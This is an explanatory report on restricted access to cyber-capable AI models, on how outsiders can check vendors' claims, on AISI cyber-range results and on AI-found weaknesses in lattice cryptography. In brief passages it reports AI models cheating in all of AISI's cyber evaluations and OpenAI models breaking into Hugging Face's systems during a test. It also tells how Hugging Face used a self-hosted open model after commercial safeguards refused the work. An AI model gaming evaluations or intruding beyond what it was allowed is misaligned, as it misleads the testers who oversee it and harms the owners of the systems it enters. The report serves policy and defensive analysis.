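OpenAI and Anthropic have found some of the same flaws. In June, The Hacker News (2026) published a list of OpenAI's findings that included four CVE numbers for dnsmasq, a program that helps devices connect to networks. Two of them, CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892, also appear on Anthropic's list of its own discoveries. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, flagged patterns matching four of six dnsmasq flaws that later received CVE numbers and fixes. Overlap is to be expected here, because both companies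 were searching a small, widely used program in the same period.

Another possible case involves human researchers. Pwn2Own Berlin is a contest in which researchers win money by attacking products through unknown flaws. Two days before it began, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams or individuals registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that the patch led them to withdraw, though they may have had other reasons. If the patch broke their attacks, several people had independently found the same flaw as the AI model.

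Firefox also shows that one thorough search doesn't find everything. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws after its search with Opus 4.6 and 271 after its search with Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber then found another 81 high-severity flaws. Some of those may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but others were probably there when Mythos Preview searched the browser. Defenders who have fixed everything one restricted model found therefore have to search again when a better or merely different model appears, and they need access to it before attackers get it.

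## Who is left outside the circle, and who should choose its members?

Defenders who need each new model before attackers get it depend on whoever controls access. For Claude Mythos Preview, that was mainly Anthropic, which chose about 50 organisations in April 2026 and named only the launch partners. Critics objected that some organisations were left out and that a private company made the choice.

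### The case for a small circle

A developer can choose the first users quickly because it knows what its model can do before anyone else does and needs nobody's agreement. If defenders' lead over attackers lasts only months, a selection procedure that takes half a year could use up most of it. A small group also gives thieves fewer accounts to steal. And if the members write widely used software, their repairs protect many people outside the group.

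Mosk's data on published flaws support starting with large firms. The 13 firms Mosk studied were the launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. From January 2024 to March 2026, their products accounted for about 9% of published flaws, but attackers were twice as likely to exploit these flaws within two months as other flaws. This implies that about a sixth of all quickly exploited flaws were in these firms' products. After the launch, a newly published flaw in their products was much less likely to be under attack already. The number of exploited flaws did not fall, so this likelihood seems to have dropped because members found many flaws that attackers had not.

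In the same figures, about five-sixths of the quickly exploited flaws were in other products, which also shows the limits of a short list. Some of those products' makers may have been among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic did not name.

Some people outside the circle accepted the reasoning. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in April that everyone was trying to get access to Mythos but that it was right to limit it for now, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

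A small circle doesn't rule out leaks, however. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions reports that unauthorised parties had used restricted models. The article argues for giving the models to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users also get access.

### Specialised software

Ten days after the launch, Bruce Schneier and David Lie agreed on Schneier on Security that it was sensible to begin with the largest vendors. Language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Schneier and Lie worried about less familiar software, including the programs inside medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. Mythos on its own would probably find fewer flaws there, but an attacker who knows how a water pump's controller works could supply the missing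 expertise and use the model for the rest of the search. A defender would need the same expertise and the same model, and Anthropic's list included few people with that expertise. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted structured access for academics, control-systems engineers and specialists in medical device security.

Two readers objected in the essay's comments. One pointed out that the essay ignored the risks of wider access, such as professors sharing the model with their students. The other doubted that anyone needs a model like Mythos to find flaws in industrial or medical software, which is often badly insecure already. The second reader cited only experience, but if the comment is right, hospitals need money to replace old equipment more than they need a better way to find its flaws.

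In June, Anthropic answered part of the criticism by adding organisations in power, water and health care. It also acknowledged that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. But it chose the new members because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. A regional bank's custom software would rarely meet that test, even though an attack on it could do serious local harm. Individual specialists had to wait until October, when they could apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's merged programme.

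Excluding independent researchers may have helped outsiders in one way. Many of these researchers earn *bug bounties*, payments from companies for valid reports of flaws. Mosk found that after the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Researchers therefore shifted their effort towards software that Mythos had not searched. But much of that software was probably not medical or industrial. Before the launch, a third of the flaws outside members' products came from three organisations that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications.

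### Operators without the staff to use a model

Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, described another obstacle at a June panel. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) reports his view that an organisation must be able to run the model, check its findings, decide which to fix first and patch on a large scale. Many can't, particularly small and rural telecom providers. Amy Robertson of MITRE, a US defence contractor, wanted early access to go to organisations that can act on the findings and share what they learn.

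That could justify leaving small operators out, as long as somebody else protects them. A rural telephone company mostly runs equipment made by other companies and can't rewrite their code. Those companies need the model, while the telephone company needs a prompt warning and a patch it can install. It may also have more urgent work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most successful break-ins still rely on basic failings. An operator that hasn't changed its default passwords would gain little from a list of zero-days.

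Until May, however, Glasswing members could not pass on such warnings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, urged Anthropic to let large organisations warn smaller ones that run the same systems, and gave hospitals and utilities as examples. Anthropic had told partners days earlier that it was lifting the restriction. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, JPMorganChase could now share its findings with community and regional banks. The change allowed members to warn others but did not require them to, and a small bank has no way of knowing whether a member has found something and not shared it.

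### Access outside the United States

Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from using its models. American allies could join in principle, but many waited for months.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April, but British banks still had no access on 29 May. According to CNA's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed from one AI company to another. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which sets international standards, argued that no country could protect its banks alone because banks everywhere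 are closely connected. Anthropic expanded access four days later and may have included some British banks, but it published no list.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament called for it to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the European Commission access to a new model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the talks, said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

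By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA to Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that they were negotiating how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. News reports in June that listed ENISA among those given access were therefore premature. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency did not get the newer version 5.1.

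The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA could use within about a week of its release. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since OpenAI was already releasing Astra to customers while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from the public. But five months is a long wait when open-weight models may catch up in about that time.

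American institutions weren't guaranteed access either. In April, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos. Several of those banks soon had the model, but the Federal Reserve itself was still asking for it on 15 July, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate, "We are not the deciders as to who has access".

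Bailey and Warsh both run institutions that oversee entire banking systems, and neither could say clearly who was holding up access. The company and the US government both influenced who was let into the circle, and an institution that wanted access could not be sure whom it had to persuade.

Members outside the United States could also lose access after getting it. In June, the US government required licences for foreign users of Mythos 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government then let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted partners", and later lifted the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees, pool resources with their neighbours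 and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

### Hugging Face's fallback

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had to rely on such a fallback in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff needed to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands.

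Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an attack.

OpenAI had been running its trusted access programme since February, but Hugging Face joined only after the attack, according to OpenAI (2026). Until then, Hugging Face was an outsider in the narrow sense that it could use the commercial models but lacked a vetted defender's permissions. An application process helps in such a case only if the defender applies in advance, since even a two-day wait is too long during a break-in.

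People drew different lessons from the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities that attackers have. His company's business depends on open models, but it was more cautious in its own account of the attack, saying the experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

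The case also doesn't show that an open-weight model can replace Mythos. Reading an attacker's records is easier than finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Mosk reports that on ExploitBench, which tests the second skill, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open-weight model that came out in July, scored 32. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers gave it 41 tasks, and it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice. The best closed models did so in about 20. A defender with only open-weight models could investigate a break-in but would probably miss many flaws that a Glasswing member would find. Small firms may also lack the hardware, though readers of Hugging Face's post disagreed about how much they would need.

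### Commercial advantage

A member that fixes its products first can offer safer software than its rivals. Some banks without access to Mythos asked in April whether JPMorganChase had gained an advantage, and CNA reported that the banks were likely to raise the matter with the US Treasury.

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing might break US antitrust law. Google could secure its browser while competing browser makers had to wait, and CrowdStrike could use a model that smaller security firms lacked. Singh noted that Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were also missing from the group and that it was unclear how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical infrastructure. She warned that competitors that exchange technical information in private may start to align their behaviour in the market, and that a court might treat the group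 as jointly refusing to deal with outsiders.

The second risk seems weaker, because Anthropic announced the membership as its own choice, and US law generally gives a single supplier more freedom to choose its customers than it gives competitors acting together. The first risk depends on what the members shared. The May change reduced both risks somewhat, though it did not give rival firms the model.

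Mosk's study provides the best evidence on whether members gained a lead in security. After the launch, the number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese firms. Relative to 26 large firms elsewhere that weren't members at the launch, it rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is much less certain. Those 26 firms are more like the competitors Singh had in mind, but the comparison with them covers only the first two months because some may have joined in June. These results suggest that members gained a real lead, but not that any of them gained customers from it.

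Stock prices are even weaker evidence. On the day of the launch, CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% and those of Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. But they had fallen 7% and 6% in one day in late March, when the press first reported on Mythos. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that the shares of many leading security companies dropped two days after the launch because investors feared that such models would disrupt the industry. Membership may have reassured investors for a day or two. These price movements don't show a lasting gain, or that anyone traded on secret knowledge of flaws.

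### Ways to choose the members

Garg compared the problem to the development of coordinated vulnerability disclosure in the 1990s and called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process" for widening access. He feared that companies deciding privately would leave out organisations essential to securing critical infrastructure. Such a process could take several forms, each helping different outsiders.

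| Remedy | Who decides | Who gains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published admission criteria** | The developer, under rules that anyone can read | Qualified organisations that the developer overlooked | The developer still writes and interprets the rules |
| **A neutral coordinator** | A body with no model to sell | Sectors and countries with little influence over the developer | Slow to set up, and governments may not all trust the same body |
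| **Sector bodies as intermediaries** | Each industry's own organisation | Small operators without security staff | More people learn of unrepaired flaws |
| **Broad verified access** | The developer, mostly through identity checks | Independent researchers and specialists | More accounts to steal, and little help for those who can't use the model |

Published criteria are the easiest to introduce, and Anthropic adopted some in October. They show a rejected applicant what it lacks, but the applicant still has to accept the company's judgement. Allowing appeals to someone outside the company would give the criteria more force.

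A neutral coordinator could correct for a developer's commercial interests and might know better which small companies make the software inside pumps or heart monitors. CERT/CC has long done similar work for individual flaws. But in its early years makers could delay repairs indefinitely, so a neutral body isn't necessarily effective. The experience of the British and American central banks also suggests that involving a government can add delay. A coordinator would have to exist, and have a list of likely members, before a developer finished its next dangerous model.

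Singh suggests a more limited kind of oversight. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration, and the department could set conditions on how long members have exclusive access and what they may share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly handled several such requests from medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate.

Sector bodies are the best fit for small operators such as rural telephone companies and small hospitals. Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which passes warnings among its members. Singh describes plans for a similar centre for AI threats, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security. An ISAC with access to the model, or at least to findings from the circle's members, could examine software that hundreds of small operators share and tell them what to isolate, so they would not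 need to run the model themselves.

Broad verified access helps people with rare expertise, whom developers and industry bodies may not think to invite. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes granting access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need and organisational responsibility, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. These controls matter more as the circle grows, because among thousands of users somebody will almost certainly lose control of an account. Developers therefore have to limit how much damage one account can do before they detect the misuse. The access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI partly do this.

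A developer could apply these remedies in sequence, immediately admitting a few makers of widely used software under criteria published in advance, then adding sector bodies and specialists within weeks. Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, estimated in June that China was three to six months behind. If he was right, setting a fixed date for each step matters more than the order of admission, because an outsider that waits five months, as ENISA did, may get the model at about the same time as attackers.

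## What can outsiders check when details are withheld?

Organisations that can't run a restricted model still have to decide how urgently to prepare for it, and most of what they know comes from the company that built it. The company may sincerely want to warn them, but when it makes an alarming announcement, it also tells customers and investors that its model is powerful. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's caution may have been justified, but the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic had little to lose from the attention while it prepared to sell the model.

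A warning can be good advertising and still be true, so outsiders can't judge it by the company's motive alone. They need evidence that the company would have struggled to produce if its claim were false.

### What the launch documents left out

Anthropic described Mythos Preview in a 244-page *system card*, a document that sets out a model's abilities, test results and risks. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not selling. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Such scores let readers compare models, but few people outside Anthropic could run Mythos Preview to check them.

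The card contained much less about the search for unknown flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, points out that the card's seven pages on cybersecurity include neither a count of zero-days nor a false alarm rate. Anthropic claimed in its launch posts that the model had found "thousands" of zero-days, but gave technical details only for some that were already patched. The blogger also wanted a list of the flaws, which is unreasonable because about 99% were still unpatched. But publishing an overall false alarm rate would not have helped attackers.

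Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. In Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this impressive but incomplete. A contractor who agrees with a severity rating presumably also agrees that the flaw is real, so there were probably few false alarms among the 198. The figure applies to the model's unfiltered output only if the 198 were a random sample of everything the model flagged.

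In a hypothetical example, two models search the same software and each finds 200 real flaws. Model A also raises 50 false alarms, while Model B raises 19,800. A reviewer needs half a day to check each reported flaw.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Real flaws found** | 200 | 200 |
| **False alarms** | 50 | 19,800 |
| **Share of candidates that are real** | 80% | 1% |
| **Working days to check every candidate** | 125 | 10,000 |
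| **Real flaws in a random sample of 100** | About 80 | About 1 |
| **Real flaws in a well-chosen sample of 100** | Perhaps 90 | Perhaps 90 |

Both companies could truthfully announce that reviewers had confirmed 90% of the findings they checked. But one person could check all of Model A's output in about six months and would need more than 40 years to check all of Model B's.

Model B's company might choose its sample by keeping only the candidates that made the program crash in a test. If this test takes little computing time, an attacker can run it too, and the 19,800 false alarms hardly matter. Outsiders therefore need to know the number of false alarms both before and after automatic filtering to judge how dangerous a model is.

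### Publishing error rates

Schneier and Lie called for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, independent audits, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. One reader of their essay suggested borrowing from truth-in-advertising rules to make companies that publish only flattering facts share responsibility for the wrong conclusions people draw.

Anthropic has since voluntarily published some of the missing figures. By May, according to The Decoder, reviewers had confirmed the model's severity rating for only 62.4% of the serious candidates they had checked. Excluding false alarms, the share was 69%, still well below the 89% agreement reported at launch. These last two figures may not cover the same mix of severities, but the gap is a good reason not to generalise from a small early sample.

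According to Anthropic's dashboard, 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates reviewed by November were real flaws. Outside firms had not reviewed the other 31,590, though Anthropic had sent some of them straight to maintainers. The share of real flaws among all the candidates could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is a false alarm, to 99%, if every one is real. It is probably much closer to 99%, because reviewers confirmed so many of the candidates they checked, but the published numbers don't establish that.

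Anthropic could narrow the range with fairly little work. Reviewers could check 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random, which is about a sixteenth of the number they have already checked. The result would probably be within five percentage points of the true share.

The 94.2% figure has other limits. It combines the results of several Claude models, so it doesn't describe Mythos Preview alone. It counts flaws as real even if someone had already reported them or the maintainer is unlikely to fix them, for instance because an attacker could rarely reach the affected code. The six reviewing firms work for Anthropic, which acknowledges that they can make mistakes. A hospital also can't use a false alarm rate to work out how many flaws the model missed.

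### Confirmation by software makers

A maintainer's repair is more independent evidence that a flaw is real than confirmation by an AI company's reviewers, because few maintainers would spend scarce time on a repair to help the company's publicity. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than its reviewers' confirmation rate.

The other counts on its dashboard are weaker evidence. Maintainers had "acknowledged" 3,635 reports by November, but this means only that they had responded. By then, flaws in Anthropic's ledger also had 733 public identifiers, of which 230 were CVE records and the rest were advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. The count of identifiers can be too low because some maintainers never publish an advisory.

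Patches also arrive slowly. In April, when the public had to decide whether to believe Anthropic, maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws. A patch also doesn't show how many false alarms a maintainer had to read before finding a report worth acting on, or whether Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws it reported without human guidance, as Anthropic claims.

### Committing to a report before publishing it

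A company can also use a *cryptographic commitment* to prove later that it had a particular report all along. This is like leaving a sealed envelope with a witness. The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger are commitments, which work as follows.

1. Anthropic writes up the finding as a data record. The record identifies the project, the version of the code and the location of the flaw, describes how to reproduce it, and includes the severity ratings so far. Its layout follows fixed rules, because even an extra space would change the hash.
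2. A public formula called SHA-3-512 turns the record into a hash of fixed length.
3. Anthropic publishes the hash with a date but keeps the record secret.
4. Anthropic adds details to the ledger as disclosure proceeds, and normally publishes the record when the disclosure period ends.
5. Anyone can run the record through the same formula and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

Nobody knows a practical way to write a second record with the same hash, so Anthropic can't replace the original record with a more impressive one. An outsider could learn the secret early only by guessing the record, hashing the guess and looking for a match. That would be easy if the record contained just a project's name, but Anthropic's records contain far too much detail to guess.

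The commitment also keeps the original severity ratings from being changed, so if Claude rated a flaw critical and the maintainer later rates it minor, readers can see the difference.

A matching hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since the hash appeared. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To check when Anthropic made a commitment, outsiders need an independent copy of the ledger from that time.

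Outsiders also can't tell the hash of a false alarm from the hash of a serious flaw. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and by VulnCheck's count a week later, more than a quarter were marked as duplicates or withdrawn. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop its failures. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the record stays secret, and outsiders can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm.

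### Proving that a secret result exists

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a secret result is correct without revealing it. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, can't tell them apart. Ana wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince Ben that the balls differ without revealing which is red.

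Google used a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026 to support a claim about *elliptic curve cryptography*, which protects most cryptocurrencies and many other systems. Researchers have long known that a large enough quantum computer could break it, but not how large it would need to be. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. The other needs fewer than 1,450 but takes fewer steps.

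*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google consulted the US government and withheld the circuits to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. Google still wanted others to be able to check its claim, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unsupported estimate could itself do harm. Anyone can check the published proof without asking Google questions, unlike Ben, who had to question Ana.

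Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, called this a reasonable use of the technique for a disclosure problem without a good precedent. Google estimates that the attack would take a few minutes on a computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, but that estimate depends on assumptions about hardware. The proof can't show when anyone will build such a computer.

A zero-knowledge proof can also fail because of ordinary programming mistakes. Within about two weeks, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's result on every measure. The company had exploited flaws in Google's proof software, as *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains, and had made no advance in quantum computing. Google repaired the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but before the repair a valid-looking proof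 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), other people had reproduced and improved the secret circuits within two months. The proof may have encouraged them by showing that circuits of that size existed.

This technique suits claims that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a circuit gives the right answer within a certain number of steps. It could probably also work for some software flaws, by proving that a secret input crashes a particular program. It is much less useful for a claim that a model is dangerous or raises few false alarms, because people have to judge what counts as danger or as a real flaw. Someone outside the company has to test the model to check claims like these.

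### Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets models before their release and publishes its findings. The week after the Mythos Preview announcement, it called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. This was early evidence that the launch was more than publicity.

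AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts and an attack on industrial controls in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten.

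These tests partly avoid the false alarm problem because a model either gains control of the simulated network or it doesn't, and pursuing a false lead wastes time and money. But a cyber range can't show how accurate Anthropic's thousands of reports are.

Because its early ranges had no active defenders, AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on security, helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in.

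On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) led with a time of five hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median. People who read only the headline couldn't tell whether that time was typical, and readers of Anthropic's launch examples had the same problem.

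AISI published several reasons for caution. It had run the models without their usual safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. One important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. AISI also admitted that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, though they still had no login credentials (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to correct this and to test attacks that start from outside the network.

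Other limitations could have made the models look weaker than they are, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description is fair for the attack AISI tested, but the models might do worse against a well-defended company, because in the test they had no defenders to evade and began with an unintended advantage.

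The result supports OpenAI's warning about these models. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Anews reports that AISI's researchers considered their findings consistent with that rating. A model can also reach that level by being able to develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems in the real world, but a test on one simulated network can't establish that ability.

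Outside testing has weaknesses that more realistic networks won't fix. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its goal before trusting its score. AISI also depends on companies to provide their models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testers may be unable to verify whether a model is safe to release, and that companies don't have to listen to them.

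The NCSC used the December result to give advice that doesn't depend on knowing how the models got in. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models with similar abilities to appear during 2027.

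Haigh advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and fix flaws within hours. They should also monitor continuously for break-ins and practise recovering from one. They should take equipment they can't scan, patch or monitor off the internet, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged this advice wasn't new but said it had become more urgent.

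## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography?

On 2 December 2026, the day after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use. Nobody said in public which methods were weak, and there was no patch to install. Anthropic had published a separate cryptographic result two days earlier, and much of the confusion that week came from people who thought it was what the NSA had warned about.

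Websites, banks and software makers rely on *public-key cryptography*. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and it lets a software maker sign an update so that a device can check where it came from. Each public-key method depends on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. RSA, for example, relies on multiplying two prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 is harder. Nobody has published a practical way to do this for the 617-digit products in common use. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different hard calculation.

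A large enough quantum computer could break both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore standardised *post-quantum cryptography*, methods based on different mathematics that their designers expect to withstand quantum computers. Two of its standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on hard problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

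### The rumours and the lattice papers

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that in November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers what unreleased Claude models had discovered about lattices. Anthropic also told the US government. Others heard that the AI companies had found something, but not what it was.

On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He was unsure how far to believe them, and later struck the comment through. But he also wrote that he was "virtually certain" that the companies were withholding some major cryptographic discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.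 Nature and The Guardian quoted him. On 28 November an app developer posted that a lab had reportedly cracked RSA-2048, the common key size, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

The public evidence about RSA was much more limited. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis had used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, in an effort that took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. A 2,048-bit key is vastly harder to break.

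Preparations for an orderly release then added to the rumours. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of more than 20 cryptographers formed to assess such results. Hours later, an organiser of an MIT workshop renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Knodel finds it ironic that people took the existence of a group meant to give measured advice as a sign of catastrophe.

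That same day Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano and said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A short title is much easier to guess than the detailed records behind the hashes in Anthropic's ledger. According to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. The title showed that the paper was about lattices.

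Anthropic published four papers that evening. The main result is an algorithm for quantum computers that attacks some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is *asymptotically* faster than earlier methods, meaning that it takes fewer steps once the keys are large enough. Such a result can be important in theory and harmless in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³.

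| Key size *n* | Steps with the old attack | Steps with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,728 |

The new attack is useless against keys of size 256, and even the smallest number in the table is far beyond any computer. Anthropic said its real algorithm was also dramatically slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and that the company had tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat. CIRG agreed that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards.

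The papers did change Anthropic's long-term view. It became less confident in *structured* lattices and more confident in unstructured ones. Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes keys smaller, and both standards rely on them. Steven Murdoch of University College London told The Straits Times that there was "no obvious replacement" if lattice methods proved insecure. NIST has also standardised signatures based on hashes, but they are much larger, and they can't replace ML-KEM because they don't let two computers agree on a key. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise more methods with different foundations. In the meantime, it recommends *hybrids*, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both.

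### The warnings of 2 to 5 December

In the first of two texts it issued on 2 December, the NSA called discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

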